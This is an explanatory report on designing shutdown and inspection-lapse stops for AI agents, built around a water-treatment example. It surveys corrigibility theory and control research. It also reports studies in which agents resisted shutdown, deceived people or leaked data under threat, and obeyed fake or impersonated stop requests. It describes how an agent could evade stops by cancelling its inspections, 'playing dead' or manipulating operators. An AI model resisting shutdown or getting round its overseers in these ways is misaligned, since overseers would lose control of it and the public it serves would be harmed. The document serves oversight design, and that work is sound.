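An agent can also accidentally learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long one worth 8. People on the short route stop it half the time, and a stopped trip is worth nothing. The short route is then worth 5 on average, so a robot that learns from its average reward will switch to the long route. In effect, it will have learned to avoid the people who stop it.

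Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) showed that this depends on the learning method. In a method called Sarsa, the value of each step depends on what the robot actually did next, including when people stopped it, so the short route is valued at 5. In Q-learning, the value depends on the best move available next, regardless of what the robot did. Halfway along the short route, the best move is to carry on, so the route is still valued at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning ignores interruptions in this way as long as it keeps trying all its options, and that a small change to Sarsa has the same effect. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) describe the key step as treating an interruption as internal to the agent, rather than as something its environment does to it.

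This result is solid, but it covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. An agent built on a language model can read about its inspection date in an email and reason about it without ever having missed an inspection.

### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a positive reason to accept a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

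Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human. Acting without asking is worth (10 − 20)/2 = −5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, a human who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so asking is worth (10 + 0)/2 = +5 on average. The robot does best to leave the off switch working, because the human uses it only when that helps. If the human always chooses well, asking is never worse than deciding alone, however confident the robot is.

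The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses correctly with probability q, asking is worth 15q − 10, which is better than switching off only if q is above two thirds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A robot that is certain what the human wants has a reason to bypass anyone who might choose wrongly even occasionally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any robot beliefs and any degree of human irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

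If nobody answers, the default determines what happens. The table adds this case and shows the results if the action is worth +20 or −10 instead.

| What the robot does | Action worth +10 or −20 | Action worth +20 or −10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at once | −5 | +5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 |
| Asks an informed human | +5 | +10 |
| Asks a human who is right two thirds of the time | 0 | +5 |
| Asks, gets no answer and goes ahead | −5 | +5 |
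| Asks, gets no answer and stops | 0 | 0 |

Without the human, stopping by default is better than going ahead if the action is worth either +10 or −20, and worse if it is worth either +20 or −10. Asking no longer helps, so the designer again has to compare the fallback with the risk of carrying on.

The human's absence also changes the robot's incentives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish between a robot switched off by a person and one switched off by lightning, which gives no information about whether the action was a good idea. A stop caused by a missed inspection is much closer to the lightning case, because nobody has judged the agent's work. If the action is equally likely to be worth +20 or −10, carrying on is worth 5 more on average than stopping, so an agent that would accept a stop from an informed human has a reason to avoid one caused by a lapse.

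The agent may have reached that conclusion from figures that are no longer right, and the overdue tests might have revealed this. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) recommends a small, simple shutdown module that overrides the agent and has code people can verify, so that it still works if the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere. A countdown in the pump's controller is about as simple as such a module can be.

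### The shutdown problem

The robot in the off-switch game tries to serve the human. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley also considered agents with other goals. He wanted an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proved that these properties are hard to combine. Most of his six assumptions are ordinary rules of consistency, for example that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most debatable is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and one that prefers the outcome with it pressed will press it. An agent that cares enough about outcomes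 to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The comparison of V and S is the same problem with a missed inspection in place of the button, so the proof suggests that a useful agent often won't be neutral.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once somebody asks. His dog, for example, would rather eat something found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when Thorstad asks. The request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also mind ignoring it.

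Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He is probably right that Thornley's theorem doesn't establish this by itself. But the waterworks also has to worry about much smaller failures, such as an agent that delays the technician by two weeks. And during a lapse nobody asks for anything, so the agent has no request to learn from or respect. The owner can partly fix this with a standing instruction to stop when the tests expire, even if everything looks fine. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only helps if the agent follows instructions.

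Thornley and his colleagues have since tried to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent does its best in whatever time it has, but doesn't try to make that time longer or shorter. According to Thorstad, agents in simple grid games learned to do this almost perfectly. He objects that if a short run can collect one coin and a long run 100, the trained agent chooses the short run half the time, and so collects only about 50 on average. That would be a real loss for a robot that ought to recharge its battery, but it matters much less for an agent whose permission is due for renewal, because somebody else should decide how long that agent runs.

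#### Absolute priority for stop commands

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that stop commands need absolute priority. They first consider a fixed bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth 7, an agent with 14 tasks left would give up 98 points by stopping, so it stops. With 15 tasks left it would give up 105, so it carries on. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which the agent ignores the command. An infinite bonus fails because infinity plus 7 is the same as infinity plus 3, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its job from a bad one.

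Their solution is a *lexicographic* ranking. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the current command, and considers the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh a command to stop, but the agent can still choose sensibly between tasks the rest of the time. Benavoli and colleagues add that the surroundings must be able to handle the move to a safe state, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off. The agent would obey a command to shut off the town's chlorine as readily as any other, so the fallback must already be in place.

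Their argument takes the human's command as given, so it doesn't address the agent's incentive to prevent a command to stop. An agent scores the same for obedience whether it obeys a command to stop or a command to carry on, but carrying on also lets it score on its task, so it does better if the command to stop never comes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) partly addresses this by ranking several goals, which include obeying commands, preserving people's access to the off switch and telling the truth. It also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so an agent could obey every command and still do more harm than good.

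#### An agent whose main goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second. The agent would work inside a deliberately weak sandbox, with an off button just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. An agent that couldn't get out would do its job, while one capable enough to be dangerous would get out and switch itself off, much as steam opens a safety valve when the pressure gets too high.

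Conitzer shows that people using this method would never create a dangerous AI if all of the following are true:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People finish testing an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- People then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

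He calls these assumptions rather strong. The last one, which is about people, seems the least likely to hold, since a company whose product has just switched itself off has an obvious reason to strengthen the sandbox and try again. The agent also might not press the button. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that an agent given some reward for each step towards shutdown may stay on to keep collecting those rewards.

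This would be a poor design for equipment with routine inspections, whatever its merits as an emergency measure. S is deliberately larger than V, so the agent has a reason to cancel the technician's visit and let its own tests expire. Conitzer also worries that people might rely on such an agent for years before it worked out how to switch itself off.

### What agents have done so far

All these arguments concern agents with fairly consistent goals. Today's language models fit that description only roughly, so their observed behavior is also useful evidence. In experiments, some models have sometimes resisted shutdown to finish a task, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in a follow-up with three models.

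In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no malicious instructions. When the scenario involved a threat of shutdown or new restrictions, the agents did something risky, such as deceiving somebody or leaking data, in 15.8% of runs. That figure covers several kinds of risky action, not just resisting shutdown. The average across all scenarios was 20.9%, and the rate was 26.0% in scenarios where the temptation was to save effort. If the same pattern holds for inspections, an agent that inspects itself is more likely to cut corners for convenience than to cheat to keep running.

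Agents can also stop too readily. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester impersonated an agent's owner on the chat service Discord by changing a display name. In one channel, the agent checked the account's ID and detected the impersonation, but in another it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign admin access.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) measured how often seven models ignored genuine stop requests and how often they obeyed fake ones. When the models could verify the sender's digital signature, they failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of genuine requests, depending on the setting. Nearly every model did worse in earlier runs without signatures. In one setting, Claude Fable 5's failure rate was 0% with signatures and 23% without, and the open model Qwen 3.8 27B's was 11.7% with and 47.5% without. But of 32 fake requests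 planted in files and data, Qwen obeyed none and Fable 5 obeyed one, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, obeyed 26. A model that can't verify the sender may reject genuine requests along with fake ones, or obey both.

Signatures help a lot, but they don't guarantee a stop. In tests based on recordings of real programming work, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score.

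### Keeping the agent out of its own inspection

Carey and Everitt give three conditions for a good stop. The agent shuts down when a person tells it to (*obedience*), the person gives that order whenever continuing would be worse than stopping (*vigilance*), and stopping does no harm (*caution*). Putting the stop outside the agent mostly ensures obedience, but the agent can still undermine vigilance and caution.

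The agent should neither perform nor schedule its own inspection, so that the people overseeing it stay vigilant. At the waterworks, the water company should set the date, and the agent shouldn't be able to cancel the technician's visit or change the deadline in the pump's controller. It can still send reminders, since neither the visit nor the deadline depends on them.

Test results should also go straight from the tester to the program that renews the agent's permission, without passing through the agent. The tester should choose the test cases without telling the agent in advance, and make some of them look like ordinary work, so that the agent can't behave well only when it is being tested. Recordings of real work can help make tests look ordinary. When Biyani and colleagues asked other AI models to judge whether a transcript came from a test, the models gave an average probability of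 79% for tests based on real programming sessions, against 95% to 98% for those based on standard benchmarks.

Carey and Everitt warn that an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, and this could happen without anybody intending it, just because the agent is good at its job. Suppose the waterworks' agent works so well that the caretaker stops practising the chlorine test, and the daily cost of the fallback rises from 5 to 50. With no switching cost, the stopping rule would then let the site wait until the chance of a faulty sensor reached 50%, on day 693 instead of day 51. Each inspection should therefore include a check that the fallback still works and hasn't become more expensive.

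Stop commands need a digital signature, plus a timestamp and a single-use number so that nobody can record a command and resend it later. The pump's controller should check the signature itself, because a model may confirm that a command is genuine and still keep running. Renewals need at least as much protection, because a forged renewal could leave an untested agent in charge for months, while a forged stop puts the town on the fixed dose for a while.

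Strict authentication has a drawback when maintainers withdraw, because the person with the signing key may have left. Suppose the site receives an unsigned warning that the agent is dosing the water wrongly, and the warning will take a day to check. Switching to the fixed dose for that day costs 25, including the one-off cost of 20, while ignoring a true warning costs 100. The site should therefore switch if the warning has more than a 25% chance of being true. An impostor could exploit this by sending a warning every day, so after one or two false alarms the site should check before it switches. A caretaker in the locked pump room shouldn't need a signature. A wall switch that puts the pump on the fixed dose is enough, since few other people can reach it.

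Someone also has to confirm that the agent has stopped. Gunter and colleagues proved that certain kinds of agent that shut down reliably in one setting will do so almost as reliably in a sufficiently similar one. For agents that pursue a known goal almost perfectly, the proof has to rule out "playing dead", in which the agent enters a state that closely resembles being off but that it can leave. The water company should therefore check the pump's own record of who has been setting the dose, rather than rely on the agent's message that it has stopped.

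## Testing the stop, restarting and meeting the law

The pump's record can confirm that a stop worked, but only after somebody has needed one. Until then, the countdown in the pump's controller can break without anyone noticing, just as the chlorine sensor can. If countdowns like it develop a hidden fault once every 5,000 days on average, the formula for hidden faults gives a 52% chance that one left untested for ten years has failed. With a test every year, the average chance is about 3.6%.

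### Safeguards that had already failed

Early on 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, when the tank's gauge stuck. Control room staff saw a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate switch near the top should have shut off the flow, but it also failed. The petrol overflowed, and at about six o'clock its vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

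Britain's regulators reported in 2011 that the gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position after each test. The people who fitted and ran the switch thought the padlock was there to deter tampering and left it off, so testing the switch disabled it.

Nine months earlier, workers at BP's Texas City refinery had restarted a unit after maintenance and pumped liquid into a tall column for about three hours without letting any out. The column's level transmitter measured only the bottom few feet, and its calibration used an outdated density for the liquid. It showed a level below 10 feet and falling when the liquid was about 158 feet deep. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The column overflowed, and the explosion killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that technicians had begun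 checking the instruments before the restart but stopped when staff told them there was no time.

In April 2010, gas from a well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, and eleven people died. The crew pressed the emergency disconnect button several minutes after the explosion. This should have closed a pair of cutting blades on the seabed, sealed the well and released the rig. The rig stayed attached, probably because the explosion had already damaged the cables that carried the command.

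The rig also had an automatic backup, which the industry calls a deadman. If the seabed equipment lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, either of two control pods was supposed to close the blades. The CSB concluded in 2014 that faulty wiring had drained a battery in one pod and disabled it. The other pod also had faulty wiring and a flat battery, but the two faults happened to cancel out, and the blades probably closed. They failed to seal the well because the pressure had bent the drill pipe out of line. BP's investigators had thought neither pod worked.

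All three sites had a second device in case the first failed. But the same contractor had installed both devices on the Buncefield tank, and the same organisation maintained both pods on the rig, so the second device was much less independent than it looked on a diagram.

### Letting a real deadline pass

The most convincing test of a lapse-triggered stop is to let an inspection lapse. The waterworks can do this safely on a spare controller with the same software and settings as the real one, connected to a pump that moves water around a closed loop. The tester withholds the inspection record and waits to see whether the stop triggers.

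Shortening the deadline from 30 days to 30 minutes is a useful addition to testing the full deadline because the tester can repeat the test hundreds of times, but it can miss faults that appear only in long counts. Many programs count milliseconds in a signed 32-bit number, which can reach only 2,147,483,647, or 24.9 days, so a 30-day deadline doesn't fit. In JavaScript, a common programming language, setting the standard timer to 30 days makes it go off immediately.

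Boeing found a slower fault of this kind in its 787 airliner in 2015. If the four main generator control units started together and stayed powered for 248 days, a counter in each would overflow at the same moment. All four would enter fail-safe mode, and the aircraft would lose AC electrical power, even in flight.

The tester should also break the things that the stop depends on.

| What the tester does | What should happen |
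| --- | --- |
| Lets the validity and grace periods run out | The pump goes to the fixed dose on the planned day |
| Unplugs the supervisor's connection during a job | The stored deadline stays the same |
| Freezes the countdown program | The watchdog timer restarts it or puts the pump on the fixed dose |
| Cuts the power for an hour | The deadline survives the restart |
| Sets the clock back a year | The controller treats this as a lapse |
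| Sends a dose setting after the agent's permission has expired | The controller rejects it |

It makes sense to test faults one at a time first and then in combination, because one event can cause several. A flood could easily cut both the power and the network, and on Deepwater Horizon the explosion probably broke the emergency button that the crew then needed.

#### Measuring the time to the safe state

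The tester should measure the time from the trigger until the equipment physically reaches its safe state, because a log entry marked "stopped" may only show that the software sent a command. The water tank's monitor relied on the inlet valve closing in 30 seconds. If a test finds that the valve now takes 45 seconds, the tank could overflow even though every part of the stop still works. The margin should be based on the slowest result from many tests, plus an allowance, because an average hides the occasional slow result.

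#### Looking for work left half done

An agent's task can stop at any step, and one step may cause most of the problems. A tester can interrupt a 12-step task at 13 points, counting before the first step and after the last. On a spare system, the tester can feasibly try all 13 and compare the resulting records with those of a run that finished.

What a stop leaves behind also depends on where it acts. Perez lists six places to halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. If the model stops answering, instructions it has already issued may still go through. If the agent loses one tool, its program may retry or find another route. If the program's server is stopped, somebody can restart the program on a different one. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that people need to work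 out what happened. None of these stops recalls an email or order the agent has already sent, so the tester has to check the systems the agent acted on as well as the agent's own.

In *CAGE-1*, a proposed framework for evaluating business agents, Sure (2026) suggests replaying an action after its authority or the evidence for it has changed. A tester could have a finance agent request a $75,000 payment on a test account with valid permission, then send the identical request after the permission expires. Only the first request should go through. Sure also distinguishes a log, which can prove what happened, from proof that a control blocked the action before it took effect. The framework comes with no test results, but this test is easy to run and has a clear pass criterion.

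#### Testing the real equipment

Testing a correctly wired spare would not have revealed the wiring faults on Deepwater Horizon. The waterworks should therefore also test the real pump about once a year, on a quiet day with the technician present. At the earlier prices, switching to the fixed dose for a day costs 25, which is less than an inspection.

Because of what happened at Buncefield, testers should take as much care ending the test as running it. A second person should confirm that the tester has removed every test setting. Then one of them should send the controller an expired command, which only a working stop will reject.

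### When people bypass the stop

A working stop is useless while it is switched off, and people usually switch it off because it keeps triggering needlessly. Deepwater Horizon's chief electronics technician told investigators that the rig's general alarm no longer sounded automatically because managers didn't want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. In a 2006 survey, Germany's accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or occasionally.

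Suppose the waterworks has 12 false stops a year, and after each one the caretaker bypasses the stop for three days to avoid more interruptions. The stop is then off for 36 days, or 10% of the year, nearly three times the 3.6% lost to hidden faults. Cutting false stops to four a year would reduce the time the stop is unavailable by 6.6 percentage points, while testing it every month instead of every year would reduce it by only about 3.3. An operator who wants a more reliable stop may therefore gain more from fixing the causes of false stops than from testing more often.

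Providing a controlled bypass is safer than forbidding all bypasses, which probably won't work. Technicians need bypasses for repairs, and people who can't get an official one tend to make their own with a piece of wire, without anyone else knowing. Iowa's three-hour override for overdue breathalysers is a good model because it ends automatically and still requires the breath test.

At the waterworks, the bypass could be a key switch that lights a lamp outside the pump room and sends the water company a daily message. The bypass would end after 24 hours, and if the inspection deadline had passed by then, the pump would go straight to the fixed dose. An extension would need approval from somebody who isn't responsible for the site's costs. During the bypass, the caretaker would test the water by hand twice a day. The agent shouldn't be able to turn the key or approve an extension.

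Even so, a site can approve one reasonable bypass after another until the stop is hardly ever on. Carlucci and colleagues noticed a similar gap in the published safety plans of AI companies. Reviewers check each change to the code, but the plans name nobody to check the changes' combined effect. Somebody at the water company should therefore add up the bypass hours every few months and, if they are rising, find out why.

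### Restarting

The Texas City column overflowed during a restart, when many readings are unusual and people are eager to get the unit running again. Under European machinery law, releasing an emergency stop must only permit the machine to restart, not restart it. The same should apply to an agent after a lapse. When the technician records a passed inspection, the agent should become eligible to return, and a person should then decide whether it does.

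That person first needs to know why the inspection lapsed. If the technician mixed up two dates, a better reminder may be enough. If a flood closed the road, the technician should check everything the water could have reached, including parts that aren't due for inspection. If the maintenance company has gone out of business, the inspection will lapse again in 30 days unless somebody finds another company.

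The inspection should cover the stop as well as the sensor. A real lapse has already tested the stop, so the technician can check whether the pump switched to the fixed dose on the right day and whether that dose was correct. If the sensor has drifted, the caretaker's hand tests may show roughly when the drift began and whether the town drank badly dosed water before the switch.

#### Reconciling the records

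Conditions can change while an agent is stopped. The river may have changed, passwords may have expired, the supplier may have updated the model, and people may have done some of the agent's work.

Suppose a customer-service agent stops for ten days with 40 refunds waiting, and staff pay 25 of them by hand. If the agent resumes from its saved list, it will pay those 25 customers again. The unique codes that normally prevent repeated payments won't help, because the staff paid without using them. Before the agent restarts, somebody has to compare its list with the bank's records. The waterworks' agent has a similar problem if its memory still contains the low dose it chose when the sensor was wrong.

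#### Returning in stages

The agent can start by recommending doses for a week while the simple controller runs the pump. If its recommendations are sensible, it can then set the dose itself, but only within 0.1 milligrams of what the simple controller would choose. After another good week, it can return to its normal limits. The water company should decide what counts as a good week before the agent starts, because people will more easily excuse a strange recommendation once they are hoping to finish.

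The sensor keeps ageing during these stages. If the technician recalibrates it on Monday and the agent gets full control two weeks later, the next inspection is still due 30 days after that Monday. An operator with 500 sites should also restart a few first, because a fault in the new version of the agent would otherwise reach every site at once.

#### Who decides

The manager who pays the caretaker's extra wages has a reason to want the agent back quickly, so somebody else, such as the engineer responsible for water quality, should decide whether to restart it. The technicians at Texas City had no such protection from people who wanted the unit running.

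In AI companies' published plans, Carlucci and colleagues found a named person or body with authority to widen a model's deployment, but none with authority to narrow or pause it. The companies may well have given someone that authority internally.

Separating the two roles can cause the opposite problem, because an engineer who gains nothing from a restart and gets blamed if it goes wrong may never approve one. Requiring a decision with written reasons by a deadline would help, as would naming a deputy for when the engineer is away.

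#### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in roughly this sequence in the summer of 2026. According to Perez, Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, and the government validated the fix. By 26 June the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5, the version for selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

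The company had to satisfy someone else before it could bring its product back, and a small group of users got access before the public did. Both practices are worth copying. But no statute set the conditions, and the government never published a specific national-security finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was good enough. Blocking one known method is also weak evidence that no others exist.

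Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that might block or divert requests that had gone through in June. Customers restarting agents that used the model needed to retest them, especially any that sent it questions about chemicals.

### What law and guidance require

The best-known legal requirement for a stop is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act. The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act never defines a safe state. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults. The ways to achieve this "may include backup or fail-safe plans", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, so the Act doesn't require a fail-safe.

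Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July, postponed them both.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2027 | The EU's new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 15, for listed high-risk uses such as safety components in water supply |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
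| 2 August 2030 | The Act's requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Under the amended definitions, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The waterworks' agent would probably qualify, so the December 2027 date would apply to it. But a system already in use by then, unless intended for public authorities, is exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. A private water company that installed its agent in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting either article.

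Companies that want to comply early have little technical detail to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. The standards were originally due in April 2025.

#### Machinery

The new Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive and keeps its rules on emergency stops and restarting. It also requires self-driving mobile machines to have a function that lets a person supervise them remotely, and they must not be able to operate when that function is off. This is close to a lapse-triggered stop, although the trigger is a loss of supervision rather than a missed inspection.

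The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that are equivalent to the AI Act's, including those in Articles 14 and 15 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, European trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protections unsettled. They imagine a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

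EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, gives a less alarming account. It notes that the general safety requirements for machines still apply and that the aim is to reorganise the AI duties rather than drop them, though much depends on what the Commission writes. That seems fair, because the forklift's maker must still build a safe machine in 2027, although the AI Act's specific duties, such as keeping logs that could be used to settle who was at fault, will come later.

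#### The United States

No federal law in the United States requires an AI system to have a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after an incident that meets the bill's definition. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but would have to obey in the meantime. Perez notes that developers would have to preserve the model and its records during a stop, but that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. The bill was still in a House subcommittee when he wrote in October.

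California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". The wording suggests that this is an early step and the switch does not yet exist. The term "kill switch" covers disconnecting a single chip as well as a whole data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues urge policymakers to decide how to verify that such a switch has worked and to consider how much else it would disrupt.

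The most useful American document for a waterworks is a voluntary set of principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published it in December 2025 with partner agencies from Australia, Britain and several other countries. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for the system, to design the AI so that it can fail without disrupting essential operations, and to be able to return to manual control. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. An agent that sets a town's chlorine dose is borderline at best under that advice. It would be easier to defend if the pump's own controller enforced the dose limits and the agent only adjusted the dose within them.

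#### Few laws with a binding stop

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, one Californian law, two each from China and Korea, and one from Vietnam. Only those of the EU, Korea and Vietnam include a way to stop a system while it is running. Most of the others suspend a service or a licence. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence, and none of the triggers Perez describes is an overdue inspection. Operators who want a system to stop when inspection or recalibration lapses will therefore have to write that into their contracts and their own rules.

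### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-misses. He had two AI models from rival companies classify each one separately. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these (80%).

Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies that withdrew their own systems, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts and 34 from providers that cut off a service. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, and the rest depended on somebody noticing and deciding to act.

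The 80% figure shows that most reported harms were not stopped, but it can't show how often a stop works when a system has one. The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented all harm would probably never appear in it. The figure also includes cases that were over before anyone could have acted. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete.

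In 632 of the 972 cases, Perez judged that a stop was possible but didn't exist, usually because legal authority was missing. Much of this group consists of harms from fake images and similar content, which his rules counted as legal gaps. For agents, however, the missing piece was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Fifteen of those involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. These numbers are small, and the two models' answers matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models' answers matched, he changed five. Still, the result suggests that designers of agents can't leave the stop to regulators, because legal authority doesn't supply the technical means to stop an agent.

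#### A stop for anyone, and a minimum service

Perez proposes that equipment run by an agent should have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. This suits a site whose maintainers may have left, because a bystander may be the only person there. It also makes mistaken and malicious stops easier, so its value depends on the state it puts the equipment in. A public button that switches the pump to the fixed dose would do little harm, but one that shuts off the chlorine would let vandals easily stop disinfection.

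He also proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while their AI is stopped, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. Each industry would set its own minimum. This is the legal equivalent of designing the fallback before the timer, and it would remove a common excuse for not stopping the agent, that the service can't do without it. Operators would have to pay for staff and equipment that usually sit idle, so a regulator would have to check that they exist.

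A third proposal is to delay irreversible actions, for example by holding a large transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable for a while. A stop that comes a day late can then still prevent some of the damage.

### A checklist for judging a design

Wherever possible, the answers should be names, dates and numbers.

- What does the machine do when it stops, and who could that harm after an hour and after a week?
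- Does the fallback depend on anything that has lapsed, or on somebody who may have left?
- How likely is a hidden fault by the time the machine stops, and what would one day of it cost?
- Which changes to the agent or its surroundings end the validity period early?
- Can the agent change the deadline, the test results or the renewal?
- If the maintainer disappeared tonight, who else could inspect the machine or extend the deadline?
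- What happens if every machine of this type stops at the same moment?
- When did somebody last let a real deadline pass, and how long did the machine take to reach its safe state?
- How many false stops were there last year, and for how many hours was the stop bypassed?
- Who can approve a restart, and what do they gain from it?
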